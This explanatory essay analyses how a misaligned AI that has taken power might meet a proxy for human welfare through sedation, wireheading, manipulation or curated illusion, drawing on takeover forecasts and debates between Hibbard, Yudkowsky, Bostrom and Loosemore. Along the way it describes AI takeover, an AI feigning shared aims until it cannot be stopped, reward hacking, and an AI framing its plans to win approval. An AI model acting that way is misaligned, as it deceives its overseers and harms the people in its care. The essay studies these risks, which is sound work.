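# Manufactured contentment: how a misaligned AI could satisfy a concern for human welfare without giving people good lives

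## A custodian AI and the measures of welfare it might care about

Manufactured contentment is satisfaction or calm that someone produces by acting on people's minds or beliefs instead of by improving their lives. Writers on AI safety took up the idea because they worried that a very capable AI with the goal of making people happy might use drugs, electrodes or lies, if these raised the measure of happiness more easily than better lives would. Nick Bostrom calls the general failure perverse instantiation, which means meeting the letter of a goal in a way that the people who set it would reject. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of his book, gives the example of an AI that makes people smile by manipulating their facial muscles.

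### The scenario

Suppose an AI that does not share human values takes power but keeps people alive, and gives some weight, perhaps very little, to a proxy for their welfare. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something hard to measure, as a satisfaction score is for well-being. A custodian AI is one that holds effective power over people and keeps them alive.

Each of these assumptions needs some defence. Ryan Greenblatt gives a usable definition of the seizure of power in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. In his definition, AIs seize effectively all power by means other than honest trade with humans, while acting egregiously against their developers' intentions and outside the control of any other human group. Given such a takeover, he puts the chance of literal human extinction at around 25% and expects about half of the people now living to die, whereas many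 people assume that everyone would.

His main reason is that sparing people would use up very little of what the AI could gain. An AI with no motive to spare them would probably kill them as a by-product of industrial growth, for example by boiling the oceans or taking the Earth apart for material. Sparing them would probably delay that growth by less than a month, and the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. So a tiny amount of motivation might be enough. Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that an AI would have at least that much, either from its own preferences or because another powerful party would compensate it for keeping humans alive. He allows a 20% chance that so small a motive would not be enough, because the AI might be impatient or locked in a race with other AIs. That leaves a roughly 70% chance that the motive exists and is sufficient.

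These are guesses from what he describes as low-effort notes, and others disagree. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, partly because humans would fight back rather than wait for the factories to reach them. Still, the argument about resources makes survival likely enough to be worth thinking about.

Survival could still be unpleasant. Greenblatt points out that an AI with very slight motivation to keep people alive could destroy the biosphere and keep them in a shelter, since preserving the Earth would take more resources than preserving its inhabitants. He also counts as dead anyone whom the AI turns into an extremely different person without informed consent, for example by rewiring everyone's brain to approve of it highly, though he considers that unlikely. His figures therefore count the most drastic kinds of manufactured contentment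 as deaths, and only people subjected to milder kinds would be among his survivors.

### Why training might leave a proxy behind

Explanations of why an AI that has turned on its developers would care about human welfare at all, and why it would care about a stand-in for it, usually begin with what training can reward. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) contrasts goals that are easy to measure, such as persuading people or raising their reported life satisfaction, with goals that are hard to measure, such as helping people work out what is true or live a good life. A developer can try a vast number of ways to raise a satisfaction score and keep whatever works, but can't do the same for good lives, because there is no score for them. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well we can pursue the two kinds of goal. One of his examples is law enforcement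 that aims to raise the public's reported sense of security and ends up creating a false one by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints.

Much current training follows this pattern. Developers collect people's rankings of a model's answers and adjust the model to give answers that rank higher. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) note in *Positive Alignment* that the method works the same way whatever the rankings express. What people prefer in an answer need not match any fuller conception of flourishing, meaning a life that goes well as a whole.

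An AI whose training was shaped by a score will not necessarily end up caring about the score, and it is unsettled which goals training produces. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) considers the possibilities for an imagined system able to automate AI research, and two of them would leave a custodian AI pursuing a proxy for welfare. One is a distorted version of the goals its developers wrote down. If the specification tells the AI to act in humanity's best interests, the AI may adopt that goal, but under whichever interpretation earned the most reward. The other is a goal that merely went along with reward during training. Kokotajlo gives the example of a small neural network that learned to find cheese in virtual mazes where the cheese was always towards the top right. When experimenters moved the cheese, the network went past it and headed for the top-right corner.

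Kokotajlo and two colleagues each estimated the probability that these possibilities would feature prominently in such a system's goals. Their estimates were 70%, 40% and 50% for the distorted specification, and 50%, 80% and 50% for proxies. The proxy estimates also cover drives unrelated to human welfare, such as curiosity or the accumulation of resources, so only part of each estimate applies to welfare proxies.

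There are reasons to put that part low. The intended goal would also have earned high reward in training, as Kokotajlo concedes, so it is unclear why the network would settle on a substitute. Greenblatt adds that an AI reflecting on its own goals would probably endorse something less specific than a concern with the condition of the humans who happen to be alive. He is discussing motives to kill or alter people, but the point applies equally to kind ones. Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-forecasters, says more generally in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI risk, that an AI's exact goals are so hard to predict that any particular guess will probably be wrong. His team gave perhaps 10% or 20% to the guess it chose for its published scenario. A custodian AI with a welfare proxy is therefore a possibility to analyse rather than a forecast.

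However, one argument makes the proxy more likely, at least given the rest of the scenario. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes puts the chance that an AI would spare people because of preferences it got from training at only about 1%. The commenter argues that a great many things have to go right for an AI to care about humans in a way that holds up under a superintelligence's optimisation, and that if they had gone right, there would have been no takeover. On this view, any concern for humans in an AI that did take over would nearly always be degenerate, satisfied by crude simulated humans who praise the AI all day. The inference is good but not conclusive, because an AI might care about people in the right way but only a little, and take power for the sake of something it cares about more.

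### Four measures and four routes

Four measures are the most natural candidates for the proxy. Reported satisfaction is what people answer when asked how their lives are going. Psychologists who study happiness rely heavily on such answers, which they gather through self-reports and daily questionnaires, according to Roger Crisp's entry *Well-Being* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Felt pleasure is how good experience is from the inside, though training could reward only outward signs of it. Absence of distress means that people are free of pain, fear and misery, or at least show none. Laukkonen and colleagues observe that harm is easier to measure than flourishing, and that avoiding harm is easier to justify whatever values are at stake. This is some reason to expect safety training to leave an AI with this measure in particular. Satisfied preferences means that people get what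 they want. Economists took up this measure because people's choices reveal what they want, while others can't observe their pleasure directly.

An AI could raise any of these measures by improving people's lives, or it could take one of four shortcuts. Sedation dulls people with drugs until little troubles them. Wireheading here means stimulating people's brains directly to produce pleasure, though elsewhere the word often refers to an AI tampering with its own reward signal. Manipulation changes what people believe or want while they go on living in their real surroundings. A curated illusion replaces those surroundings, so that what people see and hear gives them every reason to think their lives are going well. Lies and illusions overlap, since someone who controls all of a person's news has already replaced much of that person's world.

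The table shows which route meets which measure, assuming each route works as intended. Drugs and electrodes may not work that way in real brains.

| Route | Reported satisfaction | Felt pleasure | Absence of distress | Satisfied preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedation | Only while people can still answer | Slightly, if at all | Yes | No, unless the wants fade too |
| Wireheading | Probably | Yes | Yes, while the current is on | Only the wish for more of it |
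| Manipulation | Yes | In part | In part; bodily pain remains | Yes, if the AI changes the wants; no, if it changes only beliefs |
| Curated illusion | Yes | Yes, if the illusion is pleasant | Mostly; bodily pain remains | Only wants about experience, not wants about the world |

Preference satisfaction, in the last column, is the hardest measure to raise by deceiving people. Someone who wants her children to be safe does not get what she wants by believing that they are. But an AI that tracks preferences can get around this by changing what people want instead of changing the world.

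### Three theories of well-being

Whether any of this would be bad for the people affected depends on what makes a life go well. Philosophers mostly sort the answers into the three groups that Derek Parfit set out in 1984. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* describes this division as standard and then criticises it.

Hedonism is the theory that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a person's life go better or worse for them. In Jeremy Bentham's version, only the duration and intensity of those experiences count. A hedonist would measure welfare by felt pleasure minus pain, and would treat reported satisfaction only as evidence of pleasure. Measuring only the absence of distress would leave out pleasure. Crisp describes a test case that closely resembles the sedated life. A soul waiting to be born can choose between eighty years as a human being and the life of an oyster, with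 faint pleasure and as many years as it likes. If Bentham was right, a long enough oyster life must be the better choice, which many people deny. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid this result by holding that some pleasures are higher in quality than others. Critics have long replied that whatever makes them higher cannot be their pleasantness, and that Mill had therefore abandoned hedonism.

Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. What they want must actually happen, so desire theorists can object to Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives people any experience they could want while they float in a tank. Desire theorists disagree about which desires count, and this disagreement would matter a great deal under a custodian AI. Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every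 morning, with a free supply for life. If each satisfied desire improves a life, taking up the drug improves it, and so would any desire that an AI created in order to satisfy it. Giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole blocks that result, since most people would prefer not to become addicts. It does not help with Crisp's orphan monk, who has lived in a monastery since early childhood and chooses to stay because he has no conception of life outside. A generation that grew up in an AI's care would be in much the same position. Some theorists therefore count only the desires that a person would have with full information. A custodian AI that tracked those desires would have to find out what the people in its care would want if they understood their situation.

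According to objective list theories, several things besides pleasure and getting what one wants are good for people. Knowledge and friendship are common entries, and some lists include autonomy, meaning that people make informed choices about their own lives. A list theorist would not accept any of the four measures as sufficient. For example, a satisfaction score is the same whether a person's friends are real or invented, but on this view the difference affects how well the person's life goes. The standard complaint is that such theories are élitist, because they count things as good for people even when those people neither want nor enjoy them. One reply is that the listed goods benefit people only when they do want or enjoy them, which makes contentment necessary for a good life but not sufficient.

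None of the three supports reported satisfaction, although it is the measure psychologists use most. The philosopher L. W. Sumner does defend it, and he built a theory of well-being around satisfaction with one's life.

### Why the people have to stay alive

Unlike the other measures, absence of distress is satisfied when no one exists. The philosopher R. N. Smart based a famous objection on this in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958). Karl Popper had proposed that ethics should aim at the least avoidable suffering for all, rather than the greatest happiness. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive will certainly suffer something before dying a natural death, so using the weapon reduces suffering, and on the negative principle the ruler has a duty to use it. Smart assumed that nearly everyone would call this wicked. Popper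 had other principles, against tyranny and in favour of tolerating the tolerant, but Smart thought that anyone who took the duty to minimise suffering seriously would let it override them. Simon Knutsson notes that Ingemar Hedenius had already made the argument in Swedish in 1955, against his own moral theory.

Smart was criticising a theory about what people ought to do, but the same reasoning predicts what an AI in the ruler's place will do. Let *dᵢ*, which is never less than zero, stand for the distress of person *i*, and suppose that the AI minimises the total, *D* = *d*₁ + … + *dₙ*. If nobody is alive, the sum has no terms and *D* is zero. A living population can match that only if none of its members is ever distressed. Minimising the average, *D*/*n*, would still give the AI a reason to kill. The average is undefined when *n* is zero, but the AI can lower it by killing the most distressed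 people first.

The scenario therefore requires the AI to keep people alive as well as care about their distress. If it can't reduce the number of people, *n*, it can only reduce each person's distress, *dᵢ*, so it would sedate people rather than kill them painlessly. The two conditions may have different sources. If an AI spares people because some outside party gives it something in return, as Greenblatt thinks possible, the bargain may not cover how those people live.

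The condition also has to specify which people it covers. In one of the two endings of AI 2027, a published scenario by Lifland, Kokotajlo and others, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. It later breeds human-like creatures that stand to humans as corgis do to wolves. They sit in something like offices, watch reports of the AI's achievements and approve excitedly of everything, which satisfies one of the AI's drives. They would score very well on reported satisfaction, and probably on felt pleasure too. To exclude this outcome, the AI has to care that the existing people survive, not just that someone contented does. Even that would not protect their descendants. Smart observed that a harmless method of abortion would also be right on the negative principle. An AI that kept every living person calm and allowed no births would satisfy both conditions until the last person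 died of old age.

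## The view that optimising a measure of happiness leads to electrodes and sedatives

The prediction that an AI would satisfy a measure of happiness with electrodes or drugs arose from a dispute over a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Hibbard wanted machines far more intelligent than people to love all humans unconditionally. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected fixed laws of the kind Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots, because laws are ambiguous and a superintelligent machine might look for loopholes in them. He proposed giving machines emotions instead. Simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then wire what they had learned into more capable machines, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative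 when they were not.

Hibbard saw some of the dangers. He warned that a machine rewarded for average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people. His model was a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where they need it. He also wanted the machines to predict future happiness and to take account of health and wealth. His proposal therefore involved more than counting smiles, although critics tend to remember only that part.

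The best-known critic is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of advanced AI, who suggested that Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Part of his argument in *Magical Categories* concerns learning from examples. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and 2 to the power of that number of ways to sort them into smiles and everything else. Any realistic set of labelled photographs is compatible with a vast number of these sortings. Photographs of people, cats and boats do not settle whether a molecule-sized model of a face counts as a smile, because they include nothing like it.

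His other point applies even to a machine that knows exactly what people would call a smile. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work, but once it is powerful enough, it can wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Yudkowsky stressed in a contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) that the early period would mislead the developers, who would take each happy person as experimental support for their method.

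Hibbard (2006) protested on a mailing list that any superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do, and that tiny smiley faces would certainly not fool it. He was probably right, but better recognition would not prevent the surgery. Two days later he posted a more careful design. The AI would keep relearning what happiness looks like. It would score the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it had no motive to kill miserable people, and it would combine people's happiness in a way that gave it no motive to change the number of people. It would give unhappiness more weight than happiness. It would also model what makes each person happy in the long run and how people affect one another.

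Robin Lee Powell, another member of the list, answered that such an AI would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that the measure should be long-term life satisfaction, which we recognise in people who are active, have love in their lives, do meaningful work and enjoy intelligent conversation. Powell thought the AI would then switch on the "satisfaction centers" instead, and that no fix would ever be enough.

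Hibbard's reply was better than Powell allowed. An observer who looks for work and friendship would not think someone lying still with a current running through their brain was satisfied. But the observer would easily be convinced by someone whose brain the AI had altered to find any work meaningful and any company delightful. Six years later, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded much the same thing when he wrote that the real error in his proposal was that the AI would modify humans to make it easier to give them long-term life satisfaction. He still rejected the smiley-face example and considered the argument about it moot. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) identified his old idea as a case of perverse instantiation and described an AI that has a model of each person explore a predicted future and rate it. The error he conceded is closer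 to manufactured contentment than Yudkowsky's smiley faces are, because it leaves people alive and satisfied.

### From smiles to electrodes

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) turned such exchanges into a sequence in which programmers keep repairing a goal and the AI keeps finding a way round the repair. John Danaher, a legal scholar, set out the sequence in a commentary for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute. The programmers first ask the AI to make people smile, imagining that it will tell jokes. Instead, the AI paralyses everyone's facial muscles in a beaming smile, because this is more efficient. The programmers then forbid direct interference with facial muscles, so the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. The programmers might then give up on specifying outward behaviour and ask the AI to make people happy, which it does by implanting electrodes in the pleasure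 centres of people's brains.

Bostrom argued that an AI whose goal is to maximise pleasure could do so more efficiently than with electrodes by copying people's minds into computers, recording one minute of drugged ecstasy and playing it on repeat. A custodian AI that has to keep biological people alive can't replace them in this way, so electrodes may well be its last step. The repairs fail because each rules out a method but keeps the goal that made the method attractive.

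In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considered several goals of this sort. For pleasure, they started from the neuroscientific view that it is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. An AI that maximised pleasure in this sense could add the gloss to everything people feel, or restructure their brains to add it to a single experience that is easy to supply, such as lying motionless on the ground.

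They think that an AI maximising the satisfaction of desires would probably produce the same outcome. Building and maintaining a utopia for people as they are would satisfy fewer desires than rewiring them to want nothing except to lie quietly. A single person's preferences are often inconsistent, so no world could satisfy all of them, and different people want things that only one of them can have. Rewriting their preferences would remove both problems.

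Some of these results depend on how crude the goal is. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) lists electrodes and paralysed faces alongside forced lobotomies, which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had imagined as a way of making everyone happy. Aliman and Kester point out that psychologists have much richer measures. One of them, PERMA, covers positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement, and it is implausible that a lobotomised population would do well on all five. They do not think a richer measure solves the problem, because an AI told to make everyone flourish might secretly kill people until only a few uninformed, flourishing people remained.

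A duty to keep everyone alive blocks that plan, but it still allows the curated illusion. A person in a well-made illusion could have cheerful moods, absorbing pursuits, apparent friends, a sense of purpose and many apparent achievements. If the AI scores the five elements by asking people about them, the illusion fully satisfies the measure. Richer measures of well-being therefore make electrodes and sedatives less likely, but they don't necessarily make good lives more likely.

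One might object that nobody has properly defined perverse instantiation. Wolf-Brenner, in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, observes that people use AI precisely to find solutions they had not thought of. In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that astonished even its creators. They had not intended that move, but no one regards it as a failure. If every unforeseen solution violates its designers' intentions, perverse instantiation covers nearly everything useful that AI does.

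Wolf-Brenner is right that "unintended" is the wrong test. A better one is whether the people who set the goal would reject the solution once they understood it. AlphaGo's designers were delighted with the move, but hardly anyone who asked for happiness would welcome the electrodes. Bostrom allows that the AI may know this. In his account, it would use its knowledge of what the programmers meant only to pursue its actual goal, for instance by pretending to share their aims until they can no longer stop it. Richard Loosemore and others deny that an AI could be so intelligent and still interpret its goal so literally.

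### Why the best-scoring plan tends to be extreme

Yudkowsky thinks these examples have a common cause and are not just a collection of unlucky wordings. He calls the cause edge instantiation, meaning that the plan that scores highest on a goal tends to lie at an extreme that the people who set the goal never had in mind. *Edge instantiation* illustrates this with the smiley faces. Suppose the AI has an amount of matter *R* and makes *n* faces, each using an amount *s*. Then *n* = *R*/*s*, so the AI gets the most faces by making *s* as small as it can while each one still counts as a face. Nobody asked for small faces, but the score depends only on how many there are, and larger faces would mean fewer of them.

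Yudkowsky credits the general point to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An optimiser that maximises some features of a solution tends to push the features left out of its objective to extreme values. For example, an AI that maximised only human safety would reduce human freedom to zero, because almost every freedom carries some risk and the objective gives freedom no weight. Diminishing returns to safety would not prevent this, since the AI would still give up any amount of freedom for a tiny gain in safety.

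The argument needs a conflict between freedom and safety or satisfaction. If free people were also the safest, or the most satisfied, an AI maximising safety or satisfaction would have a reason to leave them free. Where there is a conflict, the problem is worse than ambiguity. Many outcomes fit the words "make people happy", and an AI that picked one at random might well pick something ordinary, but an AI that picks the highest-scoring outcome will pick something ordinary only if nothing stranger scores higher.

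This also explains why patches fail. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI has to fill a cauldron and floods the workplace, because its score rises with the amount of water. The programmers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it uses its 50 kilograms to build machines that build more machines, which flood the workplace. The ban removes one plan without changing how the AI ranks plans, so the AI chooses the next plan down, which is much like the banned one. A custodian AI forbidden to implant electrodes could turn to drugs, or stimulate the brain from outside the skull. To bring ordinary good lives to the top of the ranking by bans alone, the programmers would have to ban everything above them, including methods that no human has thought of.

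Giving the AI a more modest goal may not solve the problem. Suppose the cauldron AI gets a score of 1 for at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, so a flood adds nothing to its score. It may still be only 99.9% certain that the cauldron will hold four buckets, since a machine could break or someone could remove the water. If repeatedly refilling the cauldron raises this to 99.99%, refilling has the higher expected score. Bostrom makes a similar argument about an AI that has to make a million paperclips. A sensible reasoner never becomes completely certain that it has succeeded, so it always has something left to do. An AI whose goal is for everyone to report a satisfaction of at least eight out of ten would be uncertain about people, who might be bereaved next year or fall in love with the wrong person. It could reduce that uncertainty by taking control of more of their lives.

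The programmers could go further and tell the AI to accept any plan that is, say, 95% likely to succeed. This is an improvement because ordinary plans would then be good enough. But extreme plans would be good enough too, and which plan the AI adopts depends on how it searches. Yudkowsky argues that a single optimising step anywhere in the search could be enough to make it choose an extreme one. For example, if the part of the AI that suggests plans favours those that take up little disk space, the AI might choose flooding the room over "add four buckets and shut down safely". It might also meet the 95% threshold by building a second AI that maximises.

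This last stage of the argument is weaker than the rest because it shows only that modest goals do not guarantee modest behaviour, whereas the earlier steps gave a reason to expect extremes. Commenters on *Superintelligence 12* objected to it. One cited the economist Herbert Simon's view that people settle for solutions that are good enough, and argued that a sensibly designed mind would do the same. Another proposed telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or preventing the world from going on as usual. The commenter argued that if the AI can't understand the second half of that instruction, there is no reason to think it can understand the first.

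The comparison is hasty, because an AI can count paperclips without judging which of its many side effects matter to people, but it needs to make that judgement to keep the world "going on as usual". Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that no known formal goal plausibly captured the idea of having a low impact. A custodian AI faces a further difficulty, because its own rise to power has already disrupted the usual course of the world.

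### What the argument assumes

Edge instantiation requires an AI powerful enough to carry out strange plans. Muehlhauser and Helm state this premise explicitly, and a custodian AI has such power by definition. The other premises are more open to dispute.

Yudkowsky's most contested premise is the orthogonality thesis, that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal. He needs it because, if intelligence by itself drew an agent towards what people really meant, the agent would not pursue high-scoring plans that they would reject. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen retells the smiley-face dispute and sides largely with Hibbard. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he argues that the thesis does not apply to language models, because they absorb human values as they learn from human writing. He also thinks they have no drives of their own, since they did not evolve to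 keep themselves alive.

Absorbing a value in this sense may mean only being able to apply it. Developers also train language models further by reinforcement, and Heylighen accepts that a real problem in that kind of training is reward hacking, in which a system exploits loopholes in its reward instead of doing what its designers wanted.

The argument also assumes that human values are complex. If they were simple, programmers could write them down in full, and the highest-scoring plan would be exactly what people wanted. Heylighen agrees with Yudkowsky that values are complex, noting that even someone choosing a product in a shop weighs an open-ended list of considerations and could not say how much each one counts. Hedonists have the most reason to disagree, since they might regard a world of pleasure produced by electrodes as a success.

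Finally, some part of the AI has to optimise hard for a score. Heylighen doubts that this is possible in the real world, where so many variables interact that no physical computer could work out the value of every outcome. He concludes that a realistic utility function, meaning a formula that scores every possible outcome, is uncomputable. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could calculate exactly what is best all things considered, but it has less force against an AI that pursues a proxy such as a satisfaction score, which is easy to compute because it leaves so much out. The AI also doesn't need to find the best plan, only one that scores higher than giving people good lives.

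A narrower doubt is whether future systems will work this way. Aliman and Kester design their remedy for systems with explicit utility functions, and they agree with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that perverse instantiation is probably not a general truth about machine intelligence. That seems right, because the argument is about agents that search widely for high scores and applies little to a system that mostly imitates what a decent person would do.

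### Why cheapness would matter to a rich agent

An AI with a planet at its disposal probably wouldn't care much about the matter and energy it could save by giving people electrodes or drugs instead of good lives, though defenders of the prediction often appeal to such savings. On Greenblatt's estimate, sparing humanity would take almost none of the AI's resources, and making people's lives good as well would probably still take very little. The savings would matter only to an AI that gives human welfare almost no weight and has other uses for everything it saves.

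Wealth does not, however, remove the risk that the measure of happiness will fall. Free people quarrel, get bored, grieve and change their minds about what they want, and no amount of wealth lets two candidates win the same election. Muehlhauser and Helm's reasons for expecting an AI to rewire people would therefore still apply to an AI with unlimited materials, because people's preferences would still be inconsistent and conflict with each other. Great resources might even make matters worse. An AI trying to make a high score as certain as possible could use them to monitor and control people far more closely than any human government could, and it would have no better use for them while any doubt remained.

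A drug might also be easier to find than a way to give everyone a good life. A good life for one person may not suit their neighbour, or the same person twenty years later, so the AI would have to keep solving the problem, whereas a single drug might do for everyone. Thinking takes a superintelligence little effort, but any search has to stop somewhere, and one that stops at the first acceptable plan will favour plans that come up early. It is hard to say which those would be. Leaving people alone is also a very simple plan, and an AI that had learned from human writing would presumably consider ordinary lives before mass sedation. The effort of searching therefore supports the prediction mainly where ordinary lives fall short of the score the AI requires.

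An example with invented numbers shows how these costs interact. Suppose a custodian AI wants people to rate their satisfaction at least eight out of ten each year and can choose between three routes. Where it uses sedation, the dose is light enough that people can still answer the question. The cost column combines materials and planning effort in a single unit.

| Route | Cost per person per year | Chance of a high score | Do people make informed choices about their lives? |
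|---|---|---|---|
| Free life | 100 | 80% | Yes |
| Curated illusion | 40 | 99% | No |
| Light sedation | 5 | 95% | No |

An AI that minimises cost and requires only a 75% chance of a high score chooses sedation, because all three routes meet that threshold and sedation costs least. An AI that maximises certainty ignores cost and chooses the illusion. The routes' chances of success differ more if the AI's goal is for everyone in a group to report a high score. For ten people whose scores vary independently, the chance that all ten report one is about 11% for free lives (0.8 to the power of ten), 60% for sedation and 90% for the illusion.

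Most agents would care about both cost and certainty. Let *V* be the value that the AI places on one person's high score for a year, in the same units as the costs. The illusion is then worth 0.99*V* − 40 to the AI, and sedation is worth 0.95*V* − 5. The AI prefers the illusion when 0.04*V* is greater than 35, or *V* is above 875, and prefers sedation when *V* is lower. With these numbers, making the AI care more about reported satisfaction can only change the kind of manufactured contentment people get, from sedation to illusion. No value of *V* leads it to choose free lives, because they cost more than the illusion and are less likely to produce a high score.

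Suppose the AI also scores autonomy by adding an amount *W* for each person who makes informed choices about their own life, which only the free life allows. If *V* is 1,000, the free life is worth 700 + *W*, sedation 945 and the illusion 950, so the AI leaves people free if *W* is greater than 250. A smaller *W* doesn't change its choice. If autonomy is a strict requirement, the AI chooses the free life whatever the other numbers are, since no other option meets the requirement. It would still have a reason to raise the 80% by steering people in every way the requirement permits.

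The AI's choice then depends largely on how it measures autonomy. If it asks people whether they feel in charge of their lives, people living in a convincing illusion will say yes. The illusion then earns *W* too, so the AI goes back to choosing it, however large *W* is.

The ranking depends on the invented percentages. If free lives produced high scores 99.5% of the time, an AI that maximised certainty would leave people free even if it had no concern for autonomy. If sedated people's scores fell after a few months, as they might if the drug wore off or left people too dull to report much satisfaction, sedation would fall in the ranking. The prediction therefore holds only if control produces high scores more reliably than freedom does, and continues to do so for as long as the AI keeps people in its care.

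## The view that an AI able to do this would know it was a mistake

A common objection to the prediction that an AI would keep people content with electrodes and sedatives is that a machine clever enough to take over the world would realise nobody wanted them. Richard Loosemore developed this objection into a full argument in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). His title comes from a remark by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip.

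### Loosemore's charge of incoherence

Most of us would doubt the sanity of a person who seriously proposed to make humanity happy by rewiring everyone's brain until they were happiest sitting in bottles. Loosemore finds it odd that writers on AI risk attribute the same proposal to a machine and call the machine superintelligent. He sees a glaring inconsistency between being intelligent enough to be unstoppable and believing that benevolence might mean doing something to people violently against their will.

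Loosemore traces the inconsistency to the design that the writers he criticises assume. Their machine describes the world in explicit statements, stores its goals in the same form and chooses the action with the highest expected score. They also assume, usually without saying so, that the machine never treats a protest against its conclusions as evidence that its reasoning went wrong. He calls this second assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. The dopamine drip scenario works only if the machine, when its programmers tell it that a design error led it to the drip, replies that it doesn't care.

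But Loosemore argues that a superintelligence would know it makes mistakes, because abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, its probabilities may be wrong, and it had to cut its searches short and might have reached a different answer by continuing. He thinks no coherent intelligence could know all this and still act as if its conclusions were certain. He expects such a machine to notice the contradiction and redesign itself as what he calls a swarm relaxation system, in which very many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. No single goal statement controls such a system, so one badly worded goal could not lead it to put people on a dopamine drip. He points out that the roughly seven billion humans then alive were already systems of this kind, while nobody had built a general intelligence controlled by a goal statement.

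The paper concludes that even the worst-designed logical machine will never become the Maverick Nanny. Loosemore's revised version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, concludes more cautiously that the machine would probably make itself safer.

He objects throughout to the use of force. In later discussion he accepted that voluntary wireheading raises serious and unanswered questions, and said he would not call someone insane for proposing to allow it for people who wanted it. If Buddhist monks asked an AI to help them into a similar state, he said, that would be their decision. He did call it insane to impose the drip on people who were screaming in protest while claiming that they had asked for it.

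This distinction doesn't cover many cases of manufactured contentment. People inside a curated illusion don't protest, because they can't tell that anything has happened to them. Manipulation can also make people ask for the treatment as well as feel content with it. When a commenter suggested that a clever enough AI could bring people round to wanting the drip, Loosemore answered that there was no evidence it could. That reply is fair for adults who start out horrified, but less convincing for a generation raised in the AI's care.

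### Knowing what people meant and being moved by it

Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the standard reply in his essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". In a passage quoted in Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Bensinger argues that programmers have to write an AI's goal while they understand human values only imperfectly, and that this imperfect understanding still determines what the AI does long after the AI understands those values fully. Telling the AI to adopt better values once it is clever enough doesn't help, because the programmers have to put that instruction into code too, and the machine has no built-in understanding of what they mean by it.

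MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett also quotes, compares the AI to people who learn about evolution. People do not decide that contraceptives are abhorrent when they discover that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction. They understand the process that made them but feel no obligation to serve its purpose, and this is not incoherent.

Loosemore says he assumes only that an AI would be consistent, not that it would share human values. The dispute is therefore about whether an AI contradicts itself if it carries out a plan it knows people would reject, which depends on how its goal is built.

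Suppose the goal is a fixed quantity, such as the amount of activity in people's pleasure centres. The AI can learn from protests that its programmers wanted something else, but this doesn't change its estimate of how much activity the drip will produce. It can doubt its estimates and its reasoning, as Loosemore wants, and still choose the drip. It never believed that the drip was what people meant, so it has no false belief to correct. Bensinger's reply fully answers Loosemore in this case. Loosemore mistakes literalness about a goal for overconfidence about facts. He reads Muehlhauser and Helm's description of a genie that recognises only precise specifications as a claim that the genie is infallible, but the description is only about what the genie pursues.

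An AI could instead have the goal of bringing about whatever the programmers meant by "happiness", which it would have to work out. It considers several interpretations, *u*₁ to *uₙ*, and gives each a probability given the evidence *E*. It then chooses the plan *a* with the highest expected value, the sum of *P*(*uᵢ* | *E*) × *uᵢ*(*a*). As an invented example, the AI is 70% confident that happiness means pleasure and 30% confident that it means a life people endorse. The drip scores 100 on the pleasure interpretation and −20 on the other, and leaving people free scores 60 on both. The drip has an expected value of 64, against 60 for leaving people free, so the AI chooses the drip. When people scream at the prospect, the AI might lower its confidence in the pleasure interpretation to 50%. The drip's expected value then falls to 40, and the AI leaves people free. Loosemore is right about this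 AI, because ignoring the screams would be a mistake by its own standard.

The reply defeats the claim that intelligence alone would prevent the drip, but it does not address Loosemore's claim if he means that sensible developers would build an AI that interprets its goal. Someone would still have to specify how evidence bears on the interpretations, and a faulty rule would be another fixed goal. According to another MIRI-linked page that Barnett also quotes, as of 2017 nobody had made a formal proposal of this sort that others had not immediately rejected.

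Yudkowsky liked the idea of code that compares an AI's goals with what its programmers intended, but he warned that an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why an AI that is supposed to check before acting would rewire anyone before asking. Yudkowsky is right about an AI that maximises approval, since rewiring the programmers is an excellent way to get it. Loosemore's objection applies to an AI that needs approval for everything it does, because it would have to get the programmers' approval before rewiring them. Even then, an AI that is trying to get approval can describe its plan in whatever way makes approval more likely.

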